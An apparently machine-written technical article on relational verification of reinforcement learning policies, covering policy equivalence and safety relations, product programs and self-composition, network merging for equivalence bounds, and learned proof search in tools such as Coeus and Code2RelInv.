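# Relational verification of reinforcement learning policies: comparing two policies for equivalence or safety

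## What it means to compare two policies

Relational verification is the part of formal verification that proves statements about two programs, or about two runs of one program. The textbook example is equivalence, which means that both programs return the same output when given the same input. Ordinary verification proves that a single program meets a requirement, such as never dividing by zero. Reinforcement learning trains software through trial, error and numerical reward. It produces a policy, a rule that maps the state an agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In recent work the policy is usually a neural network.

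Relational verification and reinforcement learning have been combined in two ways, and the same name fits both. The first uses reinforcement learning to verify ordinary programs. *Relational Verification using Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2019) presents Coeus, a tool that treats an unfinished proof as the state and the next proof rule as the action. Coeus learns which rules to try first from its own failed and successful attempts, and it verified 88% of 259 problems about pairs of programs. The second verifies the learned policies themselves, for example to determine whether two policies act alike or whether a new one crashes more often than the old. This second kind of work tends to go by other names (equivalence verification, safe policy updates) and borrows its methods from program verification, neural network verification and control theory.

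### Policies, chains and closed loops

An environment is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Adding a policy to choose the actions turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which only chance determines the next state. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) calls this the induced chain. It contains the states that the policy can reach and the probabilities of moving between them.

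An example environment has a start state S, a halfway state M and two final states, goal and crash. At S, the action "short" leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and to the crash with probability 0.1, while "long" always leads to M. At M, the action "go" has the same probabilities as "short", while "wait" leads to the goal with probability 0.95 and to the crash with probability 0.05. Choosing one action at S and one at M gives four possible policies.

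| Policy | Action at S | Action at M | States reached from S | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | short | go | goal, crash | 0.1 |
| B | short | wait | goal, crash | 0.1 |
| C | long | go | M, goal, crash | 0.1 |
| D | long | wait | M, goal, crash | 0.05 |

A and B are different rules, but neither ever arrives at M, so the difference never shows.

A policy and its environment form a closed loop because each action changes what the policy sees next. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, show why this matters for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system under development for unmanned aircraft. One well-known requirement is that its networks command a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. This is an open-loop property because it constrains a single evaluation of the network. Whether the aircraft will collide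 also depends on how the controlled aircraft responds to the command and on every later command, so proving that they won't requires a model of the flight. A comparison of two networks can likewise be open-loop, such as checking whether they give the same advice for the same input, or closed-loop, such as checking whether aircraft using them are equally likely to collide.

### Properties of one run and of two

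Many requirements concern one run at a time. For example, a single run that ends in a crash refutes "the vehicle never enters the crash state." Naumann (2020), in *Thirty-seven years of relational Hoare logic*, contrasts such trace properties with requirements that involve two runs. The simplest is determinacy, which holds if any two runs from the same initial state either both go on forever or both stop in the same final state. Refuting it takes two such runs with different outcomes. *Proving Hypersafety Compositionally* (2022) credits the general term, "hyperproperties", to a 2008 study by Clarkson and Schneider, and reserves "n-safety" for safety hyperproperties that govern n runs, possibly of different programs.

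Naumann also lists relations between two programs. Equivalence means that runs that start alike also end alike. Majorization means that when two runs agree on an input, the first program's final output is strictly greater than the second's. Refinement means that for every run of the first program that stops, the second program has a run with the same start and end.

These definitions work poorly when the environment is random. Policy A is not equivalent even to itself in this sense, because one run from S reaches the goal and another crashes. Refinement is too weak, because A and D can each end in either final state and so refine each other, although A crashes twice as often. The useful relations in a random environment compare whole chains or probabilities.

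Comparing probabilities also takes less computation than comparing runs step by step. Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* that, with fixed policies, checking a statement such as "D crashes no more often than A" requires only two probabilities, each calculated separately on the original MDP. A statement that ties runs together step by step, such as "with probability 1, both runs are at M at the same moment or neither is", requires a combined model of the two runs, even with fixed policies. No algorithm can decide every case in the general logics that allow such statements.

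### Relations between two policies

Someone who compares two policies may want to prove any of the following:

- both choose the same action in every state;
- both choose the same action in every state they can reach;
- their outputs differ by less than some epsilon on every input in a given set;
- both induce the same chain;
- both fail with the same probability;
- the new policy is no more likely to fail than the old one;
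- both stay inside one set of permitted actions.

Apart from the criteria that use epsilon or a permitted set, these criteria can be ordered from strongest to weakest, with each implying the next. The strongest requires the two policies to choose the same action in every state, and the second requires this only in every reachable state. The third requires them to induce the same Markov chain, the fourth requires the same probability of failure, and the weakest requires only that failure be no more likely under the new policy than under the old one. None of the converse implications holds.

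| Old and new policy | Same action in every state | Same action in every reachable state | Same chain | Same crash probability | New one no riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A and C | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| A and D | no | no | no | no | yes |
| D and A | no | no | no | no | no |

There is no need to specify which policy "reachable" refers to. If B agrees with A in every state that A can reach, both start at S, take the same action, and land in the same states with the same probabilities. The same holds at each later step, so B can't reach any other states. The table has no pair of policies that induce the same chain but take different actions along the way, but such pairs are easy to construct. If S had a third action, "detour", with the same 0.9 and 0.1 probabilities as "short", a policy that took the detour would act differently from A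 but induce the same chain, as long as the chain records only states and probabilities, not action names.

The result of a comparison depends on the environment and the start state, so a proof that two policies induce equal chains holds only for one environment and one start state. If the vehicle starts at M, A crashes with probability 0.1 and B with 0.05. Gross and colleagues found the same effect in trained networks. They trained 100 networks to imitate one optimal policy for a simulated taxi, which must deliver passengers without running out of fuel, and then built every induced chain exactly. The networks fell into ten classes of identical behaviour, the largest of which had 82 members, all certain to finish five jobs. When they gave five policies with identical chains a sixth job, the policies' chances of finishing ranged from 0.5 to 1, and with a seventh job they ranged from 0 to 1.

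*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2024) defines two networks f₁ and f₂ as epsilon-equivalent on an input set X if ‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖ < ε for every x in X. It also considers Top-1 equivalence, or same-action equivalence, which requires both networks to give the highest score to the same output for every x in X. Neither property implies the other. A tiny change in the scores can reverse the order of two nearly tied outputs, while doubling every score changes the outputs a lot but keeps the same one highest. If the networks output the action itself, such as a steering angle, epsilon-equivalence bounds the difference between their actions in each state. But even a small difference leads to a slightly different next state, so the bound alone doesn't guarantee the same Markov chain or the same risk.

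Strictly speaking, checking two policies against the same permitted set yields two separate facts, one about each policy. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses a strict version of this check. It counts an action as safe only if the action has no chance of leading directly to an unsafe state, and a policy as safe if its top-ranked action is safe in every state where some action is unsafe. None of the four example policies passes, because both actions at M carry some risk, so neither is safe.

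A looser set, which permits only "long" at S but either action at M, is more useful in the example. It contains both C and D, and every policy in it crashes with a probability between 0.05 and 0.1. Membership therefore proves that a policy is no riskier than A, but doesn't show whether C or D is safer. Gross and colleagues use the term "permissive policy" for a rule that allows several actions in a state, and note that exact analysis of what it allows gives best- and worst-case bounds of this kind.

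### Proofs, counterexamples and "don't know"

A verifier is a program that tries to prove such statements. It is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property to be true. These definitions come from *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025).

When a statement is false, the most useful answer is a counterexample. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement for one network, in which the verifier returns either a concrete input that breaks the requirement or the answer that no such input exists. For a pair of policies, the counterexample is an input on which they differ, or a pair of runs. State M refutes the claim that A and B choose the same action in every state. It does not refute the same claim about reachable states, because M is unreachable,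 but an analysis of the two networks without the environment cannot determine that. Claims about probability have no counterexample of this kind. D is a safer policy than A, and a run in which D crashes paired with a run in which A arrives does not refute that.

Exact analysis of a large network often takes too much computation, so many sound methods instead compute an over-approximation, which is a set that contains every possible output and perhaps some impossible ones. If the whole set meets the requirement, so does the network. But a point in the set that violates the requirement may be one the network never produces, which *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls a spurious counterexample. The verifier then can't prove the requirement even if it holds, which *FAME* (2026) describes as a "don't know" state. Splitting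 the input set into smaller pieces tightens the approximation and can make the method complete, but the computation required grows exponentially in the worst case.

Comparing two policies is also computationally hard. Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding same-action equivalence is coNP-complete for ReLU networks (networks built from linear layers and the function max(0, x)), and earlier work had shown the same for epsilon-equivalence. No known algorithm solves either problem in polynomial time for all such networks.

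A verifier's theoretical soundness also covers only the object it analysed. The attacks in *No Soundness in the Real World* exploit differences between a full-precision network and its deployed version, and they mislead every sound verifier its authors know of. Verifier implementations can also fail. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes the SoundnessBench benchmark, in which some tasks contain deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find. Because the organisers know these counterexamples exist, they can tell when a verifier wrongly declares such a task safe.

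### Occasions for a comparison

Retraining is the most obvious occasion for comparing two policies. When a deployed agent has to adapt to a new task, its owner wants the updated policy to remain at least as safe as the original on the old task. Anisimov and colleagues aim to guarantee this through the permitted set. Their experiments use two small grid worlds, Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple.

Compression has the longest history. ACAS Xu began as a very large lookup table, computed from an MDP, and engineers compressed it about a thousandfold into a set of neural networks. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes one encounter in which the network alerts seven seconds before the table does and avoids a near mid-air collision, and another in which it avoids one by turning in the opposite direction from the table. Both improvements would count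 as errors if the network were required to choose the same actions as the table.

Bak and Tran found the opposite kind of case. Even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys instantly and an intruder that flies straight, their closed-loop analysis usually found a collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear when the network turned it back into the intruder's path. The collisions also occurred when the cases were replayed on the original networks, so they are not artefacts of the simplified system used in the proofs. But Bak and Tran analysed the networks without comparing them to the lookup table, so their results do not show whether the table would have kept the aircraft apart in the same encounters.

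Quantization stores a network's numbers with fewer bits so that it can run on cheaper hardware. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (2025) looks for the fewest bits at which a controller still matches the total reward of the full-precision version. If the only reward is for reaching the goal, A and C match under this test. In *Think Before You Distill* (2026), Ruan, Gao and colleagues also compared actions. They ran quantized robot policies and, at each state visited, gave the full-precision original the same observation and random noise. Most differences between the two actions were small, but a few were large.

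The large gaps affected how often the quantized policy succeeded. In one setting, averaged over seven kinds of change to the surroundings, the original policy succeeded in 81.6% of trials and the quantized policy in 66.4%. When Ruan and colleagues let the original policy act at the states with large gaps, the success rate rose to 73.8%. When they did the same at states with small gaps, it was 66.2%, almost unchanged.

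Sometimes the older of the two policies is a trusted controller that is too slow for some hardware. Model predictive control, for example, solves an optimisation problem at every time step. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, train a network to stay within epsilon of such a controller. Epsilon-closeness does imply safety here, because they design the controller beforehand to tolerate an error of that size in its commands, so its safety and stability guarantees carry over to the network.

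The last occasion for comparing policies is choosing between candidates. Training the same network several times from different random starting weights usually produces different policies. Amir and colleagues compute, for each pair, the largest distance between the two outputs over all inputs in a domain, then repeatedly discard the quarter of the policies that disagree most with the rest. They tried this on balancing a pole, driving a car out of a valley and controlling Internet congestion. The method relies on the hypothesis that good policies resemble one another while bad ones fail in different ways, and agreement does not prove that any of the remaining policies is correct. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022) does not rely on this hypothesis, because it checks each candidate separately and rules out those that may collide or drive in circles, but someone has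 to specify what counts as bad behaviour.

### Pairs in the wider field

Checking one policy at a time is also the norm. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, July 2026) classifies methods along three axes. The first is the paradigm. Formal methods prove a property for every input in a region, while probabilistic methods bound how likely a violation is. The second is the temporal scope. Step-wise methods check a single evaluation of the policy, while multi-step methods check trajectories in the closed loop. The third is the strength of the guarantee, which ranges from sound and complete, through sound only, to probabilistic. The survey also has a column for whether a method works on trained policies without much reformulation.

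The survey by Marzari and colleagues defines only problems that check policies against a requirement, and it never compares one policy with another, such as an old version with a new one. The step-wise problem consists of a network f, a set X of admissible inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs, and a violation is an x in X with f(x) in Y. The multi-step version adds a model of the environment and a formula about trajectories. A further version asks for all the inputs that lead to unsafe outputs. The survey uses the word "equivalence" to mean that robustness and safety can reduce to the same check at a single step. Several policies appear together only in the discussion of multi-agent systems, where each member of a team gets its own check because the team fails as soon as one member does.

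The distinction between step-wise and multi-step properties also suits pairs of policies well enough. Choosing the same action in every state, epsilon-equivalence and staying within a permitted set are step-wise properties. Comparisons of reachable states, chains or failure probabilities are multi-step and depend on the environment. The step-wise definition applies unchanged if f is a single network that runs both policies on the same input, as in the joined network of Amir and colleagues, and Y is the set of outputs on which the two policies disagree.

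## Turning two programs or networks into one

Most verifiers accept a single program and a statement about its runs. To prove a relational property with such a tool, people usually combine the two programs into a third, commonly called a product program, that performs the computations of both. A statement about a pair of runs then becomes a statement about one run of the product program.

### Self-composition

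The simplest product runs the two programs one after the other. To prove that P and Q are equivalent, a tool renames their variables so that they share none, then builds a program with four steps:

1. assume that the inputs of P and Q are equal;
2. run P;
3. run Q;
4. assert that their outputs are equal.

An ordinary verifier then tries to prove that the assertion never fails. P and Q share no variables, so Q can't change P's result, and the product's final state combines the final states of both programs. The assertion therefore holds in every run exactly when P and Q give equal outputs for equal inputs. This doesn't cover runs that never finish, because they never reach the assertion.

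*KestRel* (Dickerson, Mukherjee and Delaware, 2024) traces this construction to a 1983 paper by Francez. If P and Q are two copies of one program, the construction is called self-composition. *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2004) applied it to non-interference, the security requirement that a program's public outputs don't depend on its secret inputs. For non-interference, step 1 equates only the public inputs and step 4 compares only the public outputs.

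Self-composition is sound, but the resulting program is often too hard to verify. A verifier can't try a loop on every possible input, so it relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. In the product above, P's loop ends before Q's begins, and the verifier keeps only the invariant of P's loop. Each invariant therefore has to describe its loop's result completely. This amounts to proving each program correct by itself, which D'Osualdo, Farzan and Dreyer describe as generally a much stronger property than the relational one.

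Dickerson and colleagues give the example of two payroll programs that schedule the same bonuses. The second is faster because it computes part of the bonus once, before its loop. Proving that both schedule the same bonuses requires a full specification of the scheduling service if the programs run one after the other, but if their loops run together, the proof needs only the fact that identical calls to the service have identical effects.

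### Why alignment decides success

A product can also interleave the two programs. The alignment is the choice of which steps of the first program to match with which steps of the second. Chen and colleagues show its effect with two programs that find the largest element of an array. The first sets its maximum to element 0 and loops from element 1, while the second loops from element 0 and treats that element as a special case.

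Product A starts both loops at once, which leaves the second program one element behind. Product B runs the second program's loop on element 0, then runs both loops together from element 1. For the array 3, 5, 7, the two running maxima are as follows.

| Moment | Product A: first, second | Product B: first, second |
|---|---|---|
| Before the joint loop | 3, none yet | 3, 3 |
| After pass 1 | 5, 3 | 5, 5 |
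| After pass 2 | 7, 5 | 7, 7 |
| After pass 3 | 7, 7 | (loop already finished) |

Product B needs only the invariant "the indices are equal and the maxima are equal". The proof doesn't use the fact that either program computes a maximum. For product A, Chen and colleagues write that the verifier needs a quantified invariant, stating that each maximum is the largest of the elements its program has visited so far. An invariant without quantifiers does exist. It states that, partway through the array, the first maximum is the larger of the second maximum and the next element the second program will read. But it needs special cases at both ends of the array and is much harder to guess than two equalities.

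### Relational Hoare logic

A proof can also combine the two programs rule by rule, without an explicit product program. In ordinary Hoare logic, a triple {Φ} S {Ψ} means that if Φ holds before S runs and S finishes, then Ψ holds afterwards. *Simple Relational Correctness Proofs for Static Analyses and Program Transformations* (Benton, 2004) interprets program properties as relations between states instead of statements about one state. A relational triple ⟨Φ⟩ S₁ ⊛ S₂ ⟨Ψ⟩ means that if the two starting states satisfy the relation Φ and both programs finish, the two final states satisfy Ψ. For equivalence, Φ is "the inputs are equal" and Ψ is "the outputs are equal".

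Three of the rules that Chen and colleagues list are enough for the array example:

- Run one side first (Seq). Prove an ordinary triple {Φ} S {Φ′} about the first statement of one program, then continue with the rest of the pair from Φ′.
- Run two loops in step (Sync). Find a relation that holds at the start and that one pass of both loops together preserves. Then prove the rest of the pair from that relation and the fact that both loops have stopped.
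- Peel off one iteration (Peel). Split the proof into two cases. If the loop condition is true, write out one pass in front of the loop. If it is false, delete the loop.

Sync also needs the two loop conditions to agree before every pass, so that neither loop stops before the other. The rule as Chen and colleagues print it checks this only at the start, so it would "prove" that two counters end up equal when both start at 0 but one stops at 1 and the other at 2.

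Product B corresponds to a short proof that uses these rules to peel one iteration off the second program's loop, run that iteration first, and then run the two loops in step. The logic also allows other orders, but a bad order requires the hard invariants again. Once the rules have covered both programs, only ordinary proof tasks remain, which a standard verifier can attempt.

Reasoning about both programs at once also lets a tool discard impossible combinations of paths early. Farina, Chong and Gaboardi (2019), in *Relational Symbolic Execution*, ran pairs of programs on symbols that stand for many possible inputs. One example program adds up the entries of an array and records where the total first reaches a threshold. If every entry of the first array is at most the matching entry of the second, the first total can't reach the threshold before the second does. Using this and a similar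 fact, their tool follows 8 pairs of paths per pass instead of 13. In their experiments, the method was more efficient than self-composition. Product programs often produced proof tasks comparable to the relational method's, but someone had to design the product first.

### Searching for an alignment

Unlike Coeus, the KestRel tool by Dickerson and colleagues searches for a good product without learning. It starts with the two programs run one after the other and applies laws that rearrange the product without changing its result. For example, statements from different programs can swap places because they share no variables. Two loops can also merge into one that stops when either loop's condition fails, followed by "runoff" loops that complete any remaining passes.

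KestRel stores the results in an e-graph, a data structure that groups interchangeable pieces of a program into classes. Choosing one piece from each class gives a complete product, so a small e-graph can represent a huge or even infinite number of products. Every product is equivalent to the original pair, so a poor choice can make a proof fail but can't lead to a proof of a false statement.

KestRel first tries the product with the fewest unmerged loops. If the verifier can't prove that one, KestRel runs other candidates on random inputs and scores them. The score is the average of the share of loop executions that were unmerged and the share of passes that took place in runoff loops. Lower scores are better.

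One benchmark shows why running the candidates helps. Both programs compute 2x², but the first adds x to a total 2x times, while the second adds it x times and then doubles the total. Matching their passes one to one leaves half of the first program's passes for a runoff loop, which raises the score. Matching two passes of the first program with each pass of the second leaves none, and the first total stays twice the second throughout the merged loop.

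Dickerson and colleagues tested KestRel on 26 benchmarks with loops. The verifier Dafny failed on all 26 when the programs ran one after the other, but succeeded on 23 after KestRel aligned them. Five of the 23 needed the search with scores. In one of those five, both programs sum the whole numbers up to n, but one starts from 0 and the other from 1, so the pair needs the same peeling as the array example. Some proofs also needed users to supply invariants by hand. Two of the three failures needed loop conditions that appear in neither original program, which KestRel can't generate.

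The benefit also depends on the verifier. SeaHorn, run on versions of the benchmarks with fixed-size arrays, proved 12 of 22 without alignment and 16 with it.

### Products with random choices

Two runs of a randomised program can differ by chance, even with equal inputs. *Coupling Proofs are Probabilistic Product Programs* (Barthe, Grégoire and colleagues, 2016) connects products of such programs to couplings, which link the random draws of two processes while leaving each process's probabilities unchanged.

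In the earlier example, policy A crashes with probability 0.1 on its first step, and policy D crashes with probability 0.05 on its second. A product can draw one random number u between 0 and 1 for both steps and let A crash if u < 0.1 and D if u < 0.05. Each policy still crashes with its own probability, but D now crashes only in runs where A crashes too, so D can't be more likely to crash than A. This works only if the product aligns A's first step with D's second.

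### Merging two neural networks

An ordinary feedforward network has no loops, so there is an obvious way to align two of them, which is layer by layer. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, merge a large network f_L and a smaller network f_S that have the same number of inputs and the same number of outputs:

1. The first layer stacks the two weight matrices, so both halves receive the same input x.
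2. In the middle layers, each half keeps its own weights, and zeros fill the rest of the matrix so that neither half affects the other.
3. If f_S has fewer layers, extra layers pass its values along unchanged.
4. A final layer, with weights [I, −I], subtracts the second output from the first.

The merged network's output is f_L(x) − f_S(x) for every x. The shared input replaces the assumption that the inputs are equal, and the subtraction replaces the final assertion. A standard tool for single networks can then compute the possible outputs for a given input set X. The largest norm among these outputs is an upper bound on the maximum of ‖f_L(x) − f_S(x)‖ over X, which Xiang and Shao call the approximate bisimulation error. If the bound is below epsilon, the networks are epsilon-equivalent on X. Bisimulation usually refers to systems that match step by step, but here it covers a single evaluation.

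In their first test, Xiang and Shao used a network with random weights, one input, one output and five hidden layers of 50 neurons. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 10 neurons to imitate it and computed an error bound of 26.1227. They plot the outputs for inputs between 0 and 1 on an axis that runs from −900 to −300, so the bound is about 4% of the axis's length. The outputs may not fill the axis, and the bound would then be a larger share of their actual range.

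How small the error must be depends on how close the network is to violating its requirement. Xiang and Shao also compressed 27 of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks from six hidden layers of 50 neurons each to two of 10. To check a safety requirement, they enlarged the set of unsafe outputs by the error bound and tested the small network against the enlarged set. If the small network's outputs stay outside that set, the original network's outputs must stay outside the real unsafe set.

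This test proved 18 of the 27 originals safe and left nine undecided. Six of those nine are safe, but their error bounds, all at least 0.0369, were too large for the test to prove it. The 18 successes had bounds of at most 0.0254. The other three undecided originals are unsafe, which the test cannot show because it can only prove safety.

The small networks were much faster to check. Checking one original network took 504 seconds, and checking its compressed version took 0.26 seconds, although this was one of the undecided pairs. But the table of results doesn't include the time needed to compute the error bounds, and each bound requires analyzing a merged network that contains the entire original. The time saved is therefore clearest when one bound is reused for several requirements on the same inputs.

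### Keeping the two halves linked

Computing the range of each network's outputs separately and comparing the ranges can overestimate how much the networks differ, because the ranges don't record that both outputs come from the same input. Suppose that f₁(x) = 100x and f₂(x) = 100x + 1, for x between 0 and 1. The outputs always differ by exactly 1, but their ranges are 0 to 100 and 1 to 101, which allow a difference of up to 101. Even comparing f₁ with itself this way would allow a difference of up to 100.

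Over-approximation makes this worse because the errors of the two analyses add up. If each computed range extends 5 too far at each end, the bound in the example rises from 101 to 111.

Read literally, one of Xiang and Shao's definitions has this flaw, because it takes the largest distance between any output of one network and any output of the other. However, the formula they then compute uses the same input x for both networks.

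Even after the networks are merged, a tool that stores a separate interval for each neuron would still subtract the range 1 to 101 from the range 0 to 100, because the two halves meet only in the last layer. The analysis has to record how both halves vary with x. For the random network, Xiang and Shao used NNV, which represents possible outputs as polyhedra and can record this shared dependence, but exact sets of this kind take a great deal of computation for large networks. Differential verification instead bounds the difference between the two networks at every layer.

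## Using learning to find relational proofs

KestRel ranks its candidate products with a handwritten score, whereas Coeus, a tool by Chen and colleagues, learns its ranking. Given two C programs and a relational property, Coeus searches for a proof in relational Hoare logic. Its library of 37 rules and tactics includes Seq, Sync and Peel from the array example.

The search needs guidance because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with program length. Chen and colleagues estimate it to be on the order of (mk)ⁿ for m rules with k subgoals each and programs of size n. With 37 rules, one subgoal per rule and programs of size 10, that is about 5 × 10¹⁵. The real number is smaller because many rules don't fit a given pair of statements, but it is usually still too large to try every proof. Earlier tools either asked the user to pick a proof strategy or relied on heuristics, and writing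 good heuristics requires knowing both the application and the solver.

### Proof search as a Markov decision process

A proof starts as a single goal, for example "if the inputs are equal, the outputs are equal". Applying a rule replaces the goal with smaller goals and adds logical conditions that must hold for the step to be valid. An unfinished proof is therefore a tree, and its open branches are the goals that have no rule yet. Coeus treats the construction of this tree as an MDP:

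- A state is a partial proof tree. Each episode starts with a tree that contains only the original goal.
- An action is a proof rule, which Coeus applies to the first open goal.
- The next state is the tree after that step. Chance plays no part in it.
- The episode ends when no goal is open.
- The reward is 1 if a solver accepts the finished proof and 0 otherwise.

The conditions contain unknown invariants, such as the relation that the two loops preserve in Sync. The policy picks the alignment, and Coeus gives the conditions to a solver that tries to find the invariants. In the array example, the policy has to choose Peel before Sync so that the solver doesn't have to find the harder invariant.

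Chen and colleagues chose reinforcement learning because they had no collection of successful proofs for a network to imitate, but did have a solver that could check any finished attempt.

### Features and training

Proof trees vary in size, so Coeus reduces each one to a fixed list of numbers. Some describe the whole tree, such as its depth, its breadth and how many branches are open. Others describe the first open goal, including which rules fit its syntax, whether both programs begin with the same kind of statement, and whether they contain loops or recursive functions. If both begin with loops, the features also compare the loops' iteration counts and step sizes. A neural network with two hidden layers turns these numbers into a probability for each rule.

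This summary discards a lot of information, so two partial proofs can have the same features but need different rules. This is one reason Chen and colleagues used a policy gradient method, which handles such cases better than Q-learning, a common alternative. A policy gradient method runs the policy many times and adjusts the network's weights to make the actions that led to rewards more likely.

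The standard method maximises the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Coeus can make many attempts, and each failure rules out some others, so Chen and colleagues changed the objective to

J(θ) = (1/r) · Σᵢ Pr[attempt i succeeds].

Here θ is the network's weights, r is the number of attempts, and attempt i draws from the policy's distribution after earlier failures have removed some proofs from it. The training program estimates the gradient by sampling attempts from each of these distributions and averaging the usual estimates.

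Chen and colleagues describe this as maximising the chance of finding a proof within r attempts, but the formula averages the success rates of the attempts. If two attempts each solve half of the problems, the average is the same whether they solve the same half or different halves, but together they solve every problem only if the halves are different.

### Searching in order of probability

After training, Coeus stops drawing rules at random and searches proofs in order of their learned probability. It scores each partial proof by summing −log p over its steps, where p is the probability of the chosen rule, and always extends the partial proof with the lowest total.

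Suppose that, for the array programs, the policy gives the first rule a probability of 0.6 of being Sync, 0.3 of being Peel and 0.1 of being Seq. After Peel, it gives Sync a probability of 0.9. If the remaining steps are forced, Coeus first tries the proof that starts with Sync. When that fails, it tries Peel followed by Sync, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and then the proofs that start with Seq.

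Some proof attempts fail because their conditions contradict each other, sometimes while the tree still has open branches. Coeus then uses the solver to find a minimal set of contradictory conditions, and cuts the tree back to the steps that produced them. Any other proof containing those steps has the same contradiction, so Coeus skips it. Coeus doesn't rule out other proofs after a timeout, because a timeout doesn't establish a contradiction.

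The policy affects only the order of the search. The solver checks every proof, so a bad policy slows the search but can't make Coeus accept a false statement. Chen and colleagues show that the search eventually finds a proof if the library allows one whose conditions the solver can establish. With a time limit, though, a bad order can keep Coeus from finding a proof.

Soundness therefore depends on the rules and the solver. Training could make an error in the rules worse, because the reward depends only on whether a proof is accepted. If the library contained an unsound rule, such as Sync in its printed form, training would increase its use wherever it helped get a proof accepted.

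### What Coeus proved

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments, with a limit of 300 seconds per problem and 15 seconds per call to the solver. The first checked whether a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. They applied various combinations of five transformations from ROSE, a compiler framework from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. For training, they paired random programs with their transformed versions, which produced 400 pairs. The 153 test pairs came from 80 functions in open-source software such as OpenSSL and curl.

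For the second experiment, they collected pairs of programs written by people, mostly solutions to the same programming puzzles. Some of the verification problems involved relations other than equivalence, for example that certain inputs always lead to different outputs. They trained on the 186 smaller problems and tested on the 106 larger ones.

| Tool | Solved, compiler pairs (of 153) | Solved, human-written pairs (of 106) |
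|---|---|---|
| Coeus | 136 | 93 |
| Descartes | 77 | 44 |
| VeriMap | 17 | 35 |

The paper's text and tables give different results for Coeus. For the first suite, the text gives 88.9% (136 pairs) and the table gives 144 pairs (94.1%). For the second, the text gives 93 pairs and the table gives 91. The figures above follow the text because its counts add up to 229, the total in the paper's conclusion.

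Descartes searches for proofs with hand-written heuristics, and Chen and colleagues had to rewrite it for C because the original handles Java. VeriMap transforms logical encodings of the two programs. It scored low on the 153 compiler pairs mostly because it supports only 23 of them. It solved 17 of those 23, and Coeus solved 22.

Removing parts of Coeus tests the learning more directly, and shows that the policy and the search both contribute. On the compiler pairs, breadth-first search and search with a random policy each solved less than 58%. The trained policy solved 67% with a single attempt and 73% with repeated random attempts, compared with 88.9% for the full search.

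In one of the human-written pairs, both programs alternately double a number and add 1 to it, but the second does both steps in each pass of its loop. The easiest proof starts by unrolling the first program's loop so that it also performs two steps per pass. The policy favored matching the original loops one to one, and Coeus found the right proof only after 12 failures.

The first experiment also exposed two bugs in ROSE. Coeus solved few of the training pairs at first. It had not proved that any pair differed, but Chen and colleagues inspected the ones it couldn't verify and found that ROSE's loop unrolling and its loop fission, which splits one loop into two, sometimes changed what a program computed. They fixed the unrolling bug and removed the pairs affected by the fission bug before measuring the results above.

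Chen and colleagues then used each policy on the other suite, with one attempt per problem and no search. Both policies did significantly worse than the policy trained for that suite. The researchers also approximated the policies with decision trees to see what they had learned. The policy for compiler pairs unrolled loops when this made the numbers of iterations equal, while the policy for human-written pairs did so less often. Some of the learned behavior depended on quirks of the solver. In some situations, swapping two independent statements made the conditions much easier to solve, and the policy learned to swap them, though this may be useless with a different solver.

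### Learning a relational invariant

Coeus relies on its solver to find invariants. *Learning to Synthesize Relational Invariants* (Wang and Wang, 2022) addresses that step with a tool called Code2RelInv, which takes an already aligned product program and searches for the invariant that completes the proof.

One example is a compiler optimisation that replaces multiplication with addition. The programs before and after the optimisation both count loop iterations from 0 in a variable i, and a prime marks the second program's variables.

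| Step in each pass | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Add to the result | x := x + 5k | x′ := x′ + k′ |
| Update the helper variable | k := k + 1 | k′ := k′ + 5 |
| Only if the counter is at least 5 | k := k + 3 | k′ := k′ + 15 |

The helper variables both start at 0, and x and x′ start equal. The invariant "x = x′, k′ = 5k and i = i′" proves equivalence. It holds at the start, and each pass preserves it because 5k equals k′ and k′ always grows by five times as much as k. Because the counters are equal, both programs perform the last update in the same passes. The invariant still holds when the loops end, so x = x′, as the proof requires.

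Wang and Wang call an invariant inductive if it holds at the start and each pass of the loop preserves it, and sufficient if it also implies the desired conclusion. The statement "i = i′" on its own is inductive but not sufficient, because it does not constrain the results.

Code2RelInv builds candidate formulas from a small grammar and has a solver test each one. Suppose its first candidate is "k = k′ and x = x′". If k and k′ are equal before a pass, the pass adds 1 or 4 to k and 5 or 20 to k′, so they cannot be equal afterwards. The solver traces the failure to "k = k′", and Code2RelInv skips every other candidate that contains this equality.

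A candidate invariant can also fail because it is too weak. For example, "x = x′ and k′ = 5k" is consistent with the programs, but it allows the counters i and i′ to differ, so the solver can't prove that it still holds after another pass through the loops. Code2RelInv then uses a second solver to find the missing condition, "i = i′".

A policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses which candidate invariants to try first. A state is a partly written formula and the position to fill next, and an action is a symbol for that position. A finished formula receives a reward of +1 if it is inductive, +0.5 if it is consistent with the programs but too weak, and −1 if it contradicts them. These rewards give the policy more information than Coeus's reward, which is the same for every failed proof. The policy also learns during the search for a single invariant, while Coeus trains in advance on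 a suite of problems.

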